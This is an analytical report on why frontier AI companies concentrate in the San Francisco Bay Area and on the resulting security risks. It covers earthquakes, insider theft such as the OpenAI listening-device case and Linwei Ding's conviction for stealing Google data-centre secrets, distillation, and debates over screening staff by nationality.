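# The concentration of frontier AI companies in the San Francisco Bay Area and what it means for security planning

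## Which AI companies are in the San Francisco Bay Area, and why they cluster there

The San Francisco Bay Area is a region of nearly eight million people on the coast of Northern California. The Bay Area corridor is a strip of cities about 50 miles long that runs along the western side of the bay from San Francisco south to San Jose. Most of the leading Western artificial intelligence (AI) companies have their main offices there, many within a short drive of one another.

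This matters to security planners because there are so few frontier AI companies, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Perhaps half a dozen in the West qualify. Governments, banks, hospitals and armed forces now use what they build. An earthquake, a spy or a change in local law in this one area could therefore affect much of the industry. Planners want to know how much of the industry would be affected, how badly, and what could be done beforehand. The answers depend on which parts of the industry are in the corridor, since a good deal of it is elsewhere.

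### The companies and where they are

At the end of 2026, the strongest Western models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their competitors include Meta, which owns Facebook, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which took over his AI company xAI early in the year. Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips the industry uses to train and run its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Anthropic's *S-1*, the document it filed in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public, gives the city as its headquarters. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly survey of American venture capital by a data firm and the investors' trade association, lists both companies there, with latest valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. By April 2026 each had about a million square feet of offices in the city, according to The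 Real Deal's *Anthropic signs another San Francisco office lease* (2026). Google has its headquarters further south in the Bay Area, in Mountain View, as do Meta in Menlo Park and Nvidia in Santa Clara.

SpaceX is only partly in the corridor. Its headquarters are in Texas, but xAI, the AI business it owns, built up its research staff in Palo Alto.

Google is split too. Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, where its chief executive Demis Hassabis works, and many of its researchers are in Mountain View. An event that closed the corridor would hurt Google badly, but the company would still have its London group, one of the best AI research groups in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable group outside the corridor.

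Microsoft and Amazon, both in the Seattle area, train their own models and also supply computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral, the best-known European developer, is in Paris.

| Company | Headquarters | Main places of AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | San Francisco, with growing offices elsewhere |
| Google | Mountain View | Mountain View and London |
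| Meta | Menlo Park | Menlo Park, with groups in New York and Europe |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Texas | Palo Alto |
| Nvidia (chips) | Santa Clara | Santa Clara |
| Microsoft | Redmond, near Seattle | Redmond, with smaller groups in the corridor and London |
| Amazon | Seattle | Seattle, with a smaller group in the corridor |
| Mistral | Paris | Paris |

### People, decisions, weights and computing

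When a frontier AI company is said to be "in San Francisco", its staff, the few among them who make the decisions, its trained models, and the computers that train them can still be in four different places. A security planner has to consider each separately.

In January 2026, Anthropic had 2,500 employees worldwide, of whom 1,300 (52 percent) worked locally, according to SFist's *Anthropic signs lease for entire 27 story downtown tower* (2026). Nearly half its staff worked elsewhere, even though it is widely seen as a San Francisco company. These figures count salespeople and senior researchers alike, though, and far fewer than 2,500 people know how to run a large training project from start to finish.

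Decision-making is more concentrated than the workforce. A few executives and board members choose what to train, when to release it, who gets access, and whether to shut something down. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, those executives mostly work in the corridor. Google's work in Mountain View and London, while Musk makes the final decisions at SpaceX from wherever he is. A company can operate for a month without a building by having people work from home, but operating is much harder if nobody can reach the people with authority to act.

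The models need a longer explanation, because theft is mostly about them. An AI model of this kind is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers, its *weights*. Before training the numbers are random and the model produces gibberish. Training then goes roughly like this:

- Software gives the model a stretch of text with the next word missing, and the model produces a guess.
- The software measures how far the guess was from the real word.
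- It shifts every weight very slightly, in whichever direction would have made the guess better.
- It does this again, trillions of times, on many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months.

Later rounds of training shift the weights again, rewarding the model for useful answers or for finishing tasks. The final weights hold everything the model has learned, and they are stored as a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, about the capacity of a cheap portable drive. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more to produce that file, but copying it costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the company's permission or the safeguards it built around the model.

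A company that serves customers around the world keeps copies of its model weights in many data centers, so an earthquake in San Francisco would not destroy them. But each additional copy must also be guarded against spies, so spreading copies out to prevent loss makes theft easier.

Besides the model weights, researchers know many other secrets, such as which training methods work, which expensive experiments failed, and what the company plans to build next. Companies can't back up this knowledge the way they back up files, and it is concentrated where the researchers live.

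Finally, frontier computing consists of the large data centers of specialized chips where companies train and run their models. Most of these data centers are outside the Bay Area, where land and electric power are cheaper. The corridor therefore has most of the decision-making, a large share of the key people and their know-how, and ready access to the model weights, but relatively little of the computing hardware.

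### How concentrated the industry is

Published estimates of the Bay Area's share of AI range from 13 percent to more than 70 percent. They may all be right, because they measure different things.

The longest series comes from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. In 2021 Brookings' *The geography of AI* combined data on federal contracts, conference papers, patents, job postings, job profiles and startups, and found that the Bay Area and 13 other metropolitan areas accounted for more than half of the country's AI activity. The worry at the time was regional inequality. Axios' *A massive regional gap is opening around AI* (2021) presented the study as a story about places at risk of being left behind and did not discuss security.

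Two years later, after the release of ChatGPT, *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023) examined job postings in generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. It found that nearly half of a year's postings were in six metropolitan areas, including San Francisco and San Jose. A Brookings follow-up, *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster*, covered the year to July 2023 and found nearly a quarter of the postings in the Bay Area alone.

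The most recent edition, Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), scored metropolitan areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and business adoption and sorted 195 of them into six tiers. Only San Francisco and San Jose made the top tier. Yet it gives the Bay Area just 13 percent of AI-related job postings. (The postings probably date from 2024, the year that Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named 'AI Star Hub' in Brookings Report* attaches to the Dallas figures from the same study.)

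The fall from nearly 25 percent to 13 percent does not show that the cluster is breaking up, because the two figures cover different kinds of work. The 2023 figure covers generative AI, then a new specialty, while the 2025 figure covers anything AI-related, including an analyst job at an Ohio insurer that requires some machine learning. Brookings does find that AI work is beginning to spread to more cities, but it calls the spread modest, and most of the work it describes is using AI rather than building frontier models.

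Other organizations count companies or money. In spring 2026 the trade magazine Site Selection sorted PitchBook's list of the world's 500 most heavily capitalized AI firms by city. San Francisco had 70, ahead of New York with 44, Beijing with 23 and London with 19. The corridor cities in its table total 143. Venture capital is the money that specialist funds put into young companies. TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026) gives worldwide venture capital figures compiled by the business directory Crunchbase and the conference company HumanX. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, cites a North American estimate by the consultancy BCG.

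| What the source counted | Period | Bay Area share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related job postings, US | published July 2025 | 13% | Brookings |
| Generative AI job postings, US | year to July 2023 | nearly 25% | Brookings |
| All venture deals, US | second quarter of 2026 | 21% | PitchBook-NVCA |
| AI venture deals, world | 2025 | 22% | TechBriefly |
| 500 most capitalized AI firms, world | spring 2026 | at least 29% | Site Selection |
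| AI venture dollars, world | 2025 | about 60% | TechBriefly |
| All venture dollars, US | second quarter of 2026 | 69% | PitchBook-NVCA |
| AI venture dollars, North America | published February 2026 | over 70% | MUFG |

The Bay Area's share is between a fifth and a third when measured by number of deals or firms, but 60 percent or more when measured by dollars, because its deals are much bigger. Based on the PitchBook-NVCA table, the average deal there in the second quarter of 2026 was about $130 million, compared with about $16 million in the rest of the country.

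Much of that came from Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single round that quarter. Without that round, the Bay Area's share of American venture dollars drops from 69 percent to about 43 percent. Any quarterly dollar share from this period therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI or Anthropic was raising money. For a longer view, BPM's *Why the Bay Area Still Attracts the World's Growth Companies* (2026) puts the region's share of American venture capital at roughly half in 2025, against a ten-year average of 37 percent. BPM is an advisory firm that wants to attract clients there, but its 2025 figure is consistent with NVCA (2026), which puts California's share at about 60 percent that year.

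For security planning, dollar figures also overstate the Bay Area's share of the industry, because they record money at a company's headquarters and AI companies spend much of it on computing elsewhere. A billion dollars raised in San Francisco may pay for chips and buildings in another state. Job postings understate the Bay Area's share because they give a frontier researcher and a hospital data analyst the same weight.

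A planner would most like to know how many people can train a frontier model and where they live, but none of these sources gives that count. PitchBook-NVCA comes closest, judging that such people are scarce and cluster on the West Coast, particularly in the Bay Area. The list of companies may be better evidence than any of the percentages. Of the five Western companies competing hardest at the frontier, four have their headquarters in the corridor, and the fifth, SpaceX, has AI researchers there.

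### Why the cluster persists

AI companies cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area because each gains from the others' workers, ideas and investors. Economists call this tendency of firms in one trade to gather in one place *agglomeration*. It keeps the companies together despite San Francisco's high rents and earthquakes, and even though AI researchers need little more than a laptop and a network connection to reach computers a thousand miles away. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* traces the argument back to the economist Alfred Marshall in the 1890s and, more recently, to Michael Porter of Harvard Business School.

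A company that needs to hire thirty specialists within a few months can find them in the Bay Area, because other companies have already brought them there. A specialist who joins a risky startup can apply to a dozen other employers without moving if it fails. Companies and workers both take bigger risks because the other is nearby. A rival city would have to attract both at the same time, since neither has much reason to move there first.

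When researchers move to a nearby company, they bring their ideas, general skill and judgment with them. Much of what matters in training a large model is never published, especially the list of things that didn't work. Former OpenAI executives, for example, founded Anthropic and based it in the same city as OpenAI.

Bay Area companies are also close to investors. Over the past decade, the region's funds have received half of all the money that investors committed to American venture capital, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), which adds that smaller markets without local capital have trouble keeping their best companies. Proximity to investors is probably the weakest reason for the clustering, at least for the biggest firms. NVCA finds that California investors now put money into companies in every state, up from 40 states in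 2007, and a company that can raise $65 billion at a time can raise it from anywhere. Nearby investors matter most to a startup with five employees and no revenue. Today's frontier companies started that way, and by the time they no longer needed nearby investors, they had leases, staff and habits in San Francisco.

California law also encourages this clustering. In much of the United States, an employer can ask a new hire to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for some months or years after leaving. California courts refuse to enforce nearly all such agreements under a rule that dates from 1872, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. An OpenAI researcher can therefore resign on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helps explain why Silicon Valley pulled ahead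 of the technology industry around Boston, where courts did enforce non-competes. The region's success depends partly on this movement between companies, but it also makes security harder. Employees have no right to take documents or trade secrets with them, yet people who know a company's secrets regularly and legally go to work for its competitors.

In its 2023 analysis, Brookings pointed out that adapting an existing AI model is cheap and could happen in any city, while training a frontier model from scratch takes money, rare expertise and computing power on a scale that favors established companies in established places. It also cited work by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that over 20 years most disruptive technologies stayed highly concentrated in the places where they began.

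Each AI company that comes to the Bay Area improves the labor market, the flow of ideas and the choice of investors there, which attracts more companies.

### What the research on deep-learning clusters found

That account is plausible, but people tell similar stories about any successful place after the fact. The most careful test for AI is now several years old. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) examines where deep learning research took hold. Deep learning, the technique behind all of today's frontier models, uses networks of simple artificial "neurons" arranged in many layers.

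The study took about 134,000 computer science and machine learning papers from a public archive, used software to identify the ones about deep learning, and assigned each paper to a region by its authors' institutions. It used a business directory to identify the kinds of companies operating in each region. Each region's specialization score is the share of its papers that concern deep learning, divided by the same share for all regions combined. A region where 10 percent of papers concern deep learning, against 5 percent overall, scores 2.

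One study found that deep-learning research was more geographically concentrated than computer science as a whole in every period it examined. The leading regions' share of highly cited papers fell suddenly around 2012, when deep learning took off and newcomers entered the field, and then rose again. New industries usually follow this pattern, with an open phase followed by a shake-out, so the study raised the possibility that the window for new hubs was already closing.

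Next they tested whether regions that already had both related research and related companies were more likely to specialize in deep learning after 2012. Across 451 regions, the combination did predict later specialization, with a coefficient of 0.23 and a standard error of 0.11, which is just within the usual threshold for statistical significance. Once the model included the combination, related research alone, such as a good university department, did not predict specialization.

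The study is decent evidence that AI research clusters more than its parent field and that mixing research with industry goes along with success, but it can't show how much a company would lose by leaving the Bay Area. The full model explains only about a sixth of the variation between regions. Klinger and colleagues say that skills, finance or helpful local policy could explain the pattern, and that they cannot tell whether companies benefit from shared ideas, a shared pool of workers or easier access to funding. Their American regions appear to be whole states, so the region containing the Bay Area also contains Los Angeles. The data also predate the large language models that made OpenAI and Anthropic famous.

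A planner needs that last quantity because it measures how much would be lost through *dispersal*, the policy of spreading people or facilities over several regions so that one event cannot reach them all. Klinger and colleagues note that spreading research out might let more places find uses for it, but might also weaken the gains from clustering. Nobody has reliably estimated the loss for frontier AI.

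### Forces that pull the other way

The corridor is an expensive and sometimes unwelcoming place to do business. BPM, though enthusiastic overall, reports that the Bay Area has lost close to 50,000 jobs since 2022, nearly all of them in technology, and that its costs remain among the highest in the country. AI wealth is pushing up housing prices. In KTVU's *San Francisco-based Anthropic files for IPO with $965 billion valuation*, a San Francisco realtor says that all-cash offers in one district rose from about a quarter of home sales to roughly 40 percent within a year, and expects more such offers from Anthropic employees. One realtor's account of one district is limited evidence, but the upward trend in prices is hard to doubt. Higher prices make it harder to hire people who don't already own shares in an AI company, including the teachers, nurses and electricians a city needs after a disaster.

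In December 2026, after Anthropic leased a warehouse in the Mission District, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors proposed restricting AI labs in protected industrial zones (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Leaders Consider Restricting AI Labs In Industrial Districts*). The stated concerns are displacement and lost jobs. The proposal would affect only those zones and is not yet law.

Meanwhile the companies are growing in other places. Anthropic is the best-documented case:

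- In New York it had 15,000 square feet until The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026) reported in July that it had taken a whole building of 466,000 square feet, nearly half the size of its San Francisco offices that spring.
- It is expanding in Seattle, according to Seattle DJC's *Anthropic expands footprint at Dexter Yard* (2026).
- Petersen (2026), in *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies*, reported growth in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT.
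- In Zurich it has rented space for about 150 people, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Presse* (2026), which relays a Swiss newspaper report.

This is dispersal for some purposes, but Anthropic is adding offices rather than moving them. Its January lease on a San Francisco tower runs for 13 years, to about 2039. *Anthropic leases more office space in San Francisco* (Malone Méndez, 2026) reports that the property firm CBRE expects more than 50,000 additional AI workers in San Francisco and the Bay Area by 2030, and expects AI firms' office space to grow from 5 million to 21 million square feet. Forecasts by property firms deserve some suspicion, and this one predates the autumn fall in AI share prices. Even so, the number of people at risk in a region can rise while its share of the industry falls.

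The square footage in a lease also doesn't show who will work in the building, which matters most for *continuity planning*. This means preparing an organization to keep working, or to recover, after it loses a site, staff or services. Anthropic will not gain a second research group if it fills the New York building with salespeople and lawyers. The company could survive the loss of its headquarters for months if the building instead houses engineers who hold the right access and have practiced running its systems without San Francisco.

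*As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reported in December 2026 that New York had passed the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years in fund closes by emerging managers, which are newer venture firms, mostly with small funds. This shift may seed companies in other cities over the next decade, but it does little to change where frontier companies are today, because they need far more money than such funds can supply. MUFG's figures are consistent with this, showing AI startups spreading across the country while the money for the largest ones stays in the Bay Area.

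The companies are unlikely to disperse much on their own. A company that leaves the corridor gives up the hiring pool and the flow of ideas, and it bears that loss alone, while much of the benefit, a national industry that no single event can stop, goes to everyone else. Each company can therefore have sensible reasons to stay, and their combined choices can still create more risk than the country would choose. If a government wants more dispersal than the companies find convenient, it will probably have to pay for it or require it.

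### Three kinds of risk

The main danger for planners is *correlated risk*, the chance that one event harms several companies at once because they share a location or depend on the same thing. With an ordinary business risk, such as a fire that closes one company's office, customers go to a competitor and the country loses little. But if the competitor is two streets away on the same power line, one event could close both companies, and customers may have nowhere to go. Correlated risk takes three forms in the corridor, and each affects a different mix of people, decisions, weights and computing.

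**Loss of capacity** means that companies can no longer do their work because staff are hurt or cut off, buildings are unusable, or power and networks fail. An earthquake is the obvious cause, and violence against staff is another. The main risk is to people and decision-making, since copies of the weights and most of the computers are elsewhere. The severity of the loss would depend on how long the systems elsewhere could run without anyone in San Francisco looking after them.

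**Theft of secrets** covers both model weights and know-how. The effect of clustering is less obvious here. A foreign intelligence service can look for recruits from several companies at the same conferences, apartment buildings and dinner parties, and frequent job changes make it harder to notice someone who moves for bad reasons. But a thief who works through the internet doesn't need to be in California, and having the companies close together also helps investigators. The particular danger is an *insider*, a person who misuses legitimate access to a company's premises or systems.

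**Dependence on whoever governs the place** is the slowest of the three and the easiest to overlook. San Francisco issues a local company's building permits, California sets its employment law and now its AI safety law, and the United States government controls its export licenses and its foreign employees' visas. A decision at any of these levels affects most Western frontier AI companies at once. Californians may see this as useful leverage over a powerful industry, while a European or Asian government that relies on the same companies but has no vote in any of these places may see it as a weakness in its own supply.

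## Employees accused of taking secrets: the OpenAI listening device and the Google trade-secret trial

Two federal cases in San Francisco involve engineers at frontier AI companies. In the first, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027. In the second, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI data centers. Neither case is publicly known to have involved model weights.

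### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a press release based on the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on September 30, 2026, and concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, but that cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him near it on several dates.

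Members of a team that searches for hidden surveillance equipment found the recorder while sweeping the room, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI contacted the FBI. The company said in a statement that it had used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who planted it (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

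The conference room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one. The FBI says that on October 5 this camera filmed Alfozan entering the room and checking the place where the recorder had been. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his identification and a second recorder in another room. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

Forlini calls the October 5 visit a continued breakdown in security, because OpenAI says it restricted Alfozan's access to systems and parts of the office between the discovery and the arrest. That may be right, but if the restrictions came after October 5, OpenAI may have left the room open on purpose so the camera could film whoever came back. The company did say it coordinated the timing of the firing with the FBI.

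Alfozan is charged with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. He pleaded not guilty on November 6. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The company said this early on and had an interest in reassuring its customers, but nothing public contradicts it. The statement doesn't cover what people said in the room. When the case became public, it was unclear what, if anything, the recorder had captured, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026). Forlini reported that neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

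A competitor could learn from a recording of an executive meeting which research had failed, or a foreign government could learn what American officials had asked the company to do, though neither could use the recording to build or run a model. Encryption and access controls on the weights do not protect this kind of information. If a company's senior people all meet in one building, someone could hear most of it by listening in a few rooms.

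### Whether a foreign government was involved

Officials presented the arrest as a national security matter from the first day. In the Justice Department's release, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats." Alfozan is charged with eavesdropping, and the charge includes no allegation of working for anyone.

In a court filing arguing that Alfozan should stay in jail, prosecutors alleged that he was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED, adds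 that the royal allegedly wrote in May that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and that Alfozan allegedly signaled agreement.

Prosecutors also pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. They said the Saudi government had paid for the tickets of Alfozan's wife and infant son, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after the first flight fell through. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the man was related to her by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover the whole bail bond, whatever its size, an offer that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared to a blank check. On October 19, Tse ruled that Alfozan was a flight risk and must stay in jail.

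Five weeks later Tse changed his mind. The defense had filed a motion saying prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said at the November 24 hearing, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan had to pay half, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The trial is set for January, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

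The alleged messages fit an ordinary job offer as well as they fit a spying operation. Gulf governments openly recruit AI engineers, and listening to a recruiter is legal. The consulate's offer is harder to interpret, because governments sometimes help citizens jailed abroad but rarely make an open-ended promise. On the evidence so far, a planner should count this as an alleged case of insider eavesdropping with an unknown motive, not as state espionage.

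Saudi Arabia has recruited inside a San Francisco technology company before. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with passing private information about users to Saudi officials, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. The users included dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. In August 2022 a jury convicted one of the two, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him. This history gives investigators a good reason to look for a Saudi connection in the OpenAI case, but it is not evidence of one.

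### Linwei Ding and Google's data centers

The Google case is further along, and the evidence in it is much stronger. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, worked for Google as a software engineer from 2019. For about a year beginning in May 2022, he copied internal files to a personal account. According to the US Department of Justice, the files described the specialized AI chips in Google's supercomputing data centers and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together as one machine.

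This material might save a rival years of trial and error in building the computers that train models like Google's, though the rival could not use it to run Google's models. Knowledge of how to build a large computing system keeps its value longer than model weights, which most people picture as the target of AI theft. Weights lose much of their value when a better model comes out a few months later.

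When they announced the charges, prosecutors said Ding had secretly worked with two China-based companies while employed by Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). One was a startup he had founded. He allegedly evaded the software Google uses to detect staff copying confidential data, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*.

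Newser's *Ex-Google Engineer Stole AI Trade Secrets for China* (2024) reports that Google discovered the theft and took it to law enforcement. According to the indictment, the company learned in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor event in Beijing the month before. It only then searched his past network activity and found the earlier copying. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China. The indictment also describes a colleague using Ding's badge at a Google building, so that Ding appeared to be at work in California while he was in China.

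Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, which are confidential business information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. In February 2025 they replaced these with 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft. At trial, his lawyers argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

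Like Ding's first indictment, the charges against Alfozan do not accuse him of helping a foreign government. Prosecutors added more serious counts against Ding eleven months later, and they have told the court that Alfozan may also face further charges. But in Ding's case they had evidence of the files, the personal account and the Chinese companies from the start, and they have described nothing comparable at OpenAI.

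### Suits between rival companies

Most accusations of insider theft at AI companies are made in civil suits rather than criminal cases, with one company claiming that a departing employee took its secrets to another.

In August 2025 xAI sued one of its first engineers, who had resigned to join OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI said he had sold about $7 million of its shares three days before quitting, and that he later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to taking files and trying to hide it. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements did not prevent the order, because it rested on the alleged theft of documents.

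A month later xAI sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get the company's secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the suit, finding that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to revise the complaint. The distinction between an employee's misconduct and the new employer's is important in the corridor, where companies hire from each other every week. If hiring someone who had taken files were enough to make the new employer liable, ordinary recruitment would become legally risky.

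Apple, based in Cupertino, filed a similar complaint in July 2026 over an iPhone engineer who had left for OpenAI's new hardware division. Apple claims that he never returned a company laptop and stayed close to an Apple employee who kept sharing internal information with him (Fortune, 2026). These are allegations, and companies sometimes file such suits partly to discourage other staff from leaving.

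### Does the cluster make insider theft easier?

The first argument that the concentration of AI companies increases insider risk is that people change jobs often, which makes a suspicious departure hard to pick out. Alfozan had spent five years at Meta before joining OpenAI, a normal career in the Bay Area.

A foreign intelligence officer can also reach the staff of several companies, and can try many other targets if one refuses. A researcher who has worked at three companies knows something about how each of them trains its models, so a spy who recruits that person at the company with the weakest security also learns about the other two. I think this is the most serious of the arguments, because it means that a company's spending on security protects it less than it would if its staff didn't move between companies.

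The evidence for this is thin. Nearly every known case comes from the Bay Area, but nearly all the companies are there too, so the number of cases can't show whether the risk per employee is higher there. Comparing these cases with insider cases in isolated places would help, and at least one is well documented. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, wanted jet engine technology from GE Aviation near Cincinnati, Ohio, which lacks the corridor's concentration of rivals. He had an intermediary invite a GE engineer to give a talk at a university in China, and built the relationship from there. The engineer later cooperated with the FBI, and a court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022. Xu's approach required an email address and a plausible invitation, and would have worked on an engineer in any city.

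Ding's theft didn't depend on his working in the corridor either. He needed a Google login and a job that gave him a reason to open the files. If Google had employed him in Iowa, he could have copied the same files and offered them to the same investors in Beijing.

The recorder is different because somebody had to carry it into the building. If OpenAI had moved to another state, its conference room there would have been open to the same risk. Splitting its executives among several cities might have made any one room less valuable to an eavesdropper, but they would then have held more meetings by video, which an intruder can intercept without entering a building.

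Clustering also helps security in some ways. FBI agents and federal prosecutors in San Francisco regularly handle technology theft, and OpenAI's case went from discovery to arrest in nine days. Security staff at neighboring companies can share information informally, although rivalry and antitrust concerns limit how much.

As I read the cases, the cluster clearly makes it easier for know-how to pass between neighboring American companies, and probably makes foreign recruitment somewhat easier. It does little to help or hinder an employee who has decided to steal files. A government that worries mainly about foreign states should therefore expect only a modest benefit from dispersal, and might lose some of that benefit because each new office has its own doors, networks and staff to watch.

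### Theft without an insider

A thief may not need anyone inside the company. An intruder on another continent could break into a frontier AI company's office software and reach salary records and internal messages. If the company keeps that software separate from the systems that hold its models, the intruder would get far less than an insider like Ding could.

Salary records and internal messages would still help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach, since they can reveal who is short of money or angry with a manager. A remote intrusion can therefore be the first step in recruiting an insider.

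A developer can also imitate a competitor's model without breaking into anything, through *distillation*. It sends the model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually violates the terms of service. The copier doesn't get the weights, and the imitation is generally weaker than the original. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

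| Method | What a thief could get | Does anyone need to be in the corridor? | Would moving the company help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider copies files | Designs, code, possibly weights | No, a login is enough | Very little |
| Insider records meetings | Plans and decisions | Yes, if the executives meet there | It moves the target |
| Remote intrusion | Whatever the breached systems hold | No | No |
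| Distillation | An imitation of the model | No | No |

The best defenses against the first and third methods overlap. A company can limit how many people and programs can read its most sensitive files, require a second person to approve any large transfer, and keep access logs and review them. Google had the records that revealed Ding's copying, but it looked at them more than a year too late. RAND's security levels, a scale for how well a company protects its weights, are largely about measures like these.

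### Screening staff by nationality

After a case like Ding's, some people propose the simpler measure of keeping citizens of certain countries away from frontier AI work. Critics sometimes understate the argument for this. The Chinese government has run large programs to acquire foreign technology, and Chinese law obliges citizens to assist intelligence work. An authoritarian state can also threaten an engineer's parents or siblings at home, so even a loyal employee may face pressure that an American colleague would not.

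The measure would exclude too many people. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, looked at where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were educated. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and the figures are several years old. Even so, no American company could exclude that many people and expect to keep working at its current pace.

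Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, half of them foreign citizens, and three would steal if they had the chance. If foreign citizens are twice as likely to be thieves, two of the three are foreign. A ban on foreign citizens would remove those two along with 498 honest researchers, and leave the third thief. These numbers are invented, but other plausible ones give much the same result, because thieves are rare in every group.

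The third kind of thief also has a real precedent. Abouammo, who was convicted of acting as a Saudi agent inside Twitter, was an American citizen. So are many of the employees a foreign service might win over with money or flattery, or by exploiting a grudge.

Researchers pushed out by a company or government also take their knowledge with them. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government revoked his security clearance on suspicion of communist sympathies, then kept him under restrictions for five years. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missile program. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, concentrated on economic espionage and on academics' ties to China. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published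 in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who answer such a survey may be more worried than those who don't, and many who think about leaving may not go, but an AI company competing for the same kind of people would have reason to be concerned.

The law also limits screening by nationality. American employers generally may not choose among applicants by national origin, and they may not turn away permanent residents or refugees for lacking citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export-control rules are narrower, but they can require a company to get a license before sharing certain controlled technology with a foreign employee, even inside the United States.

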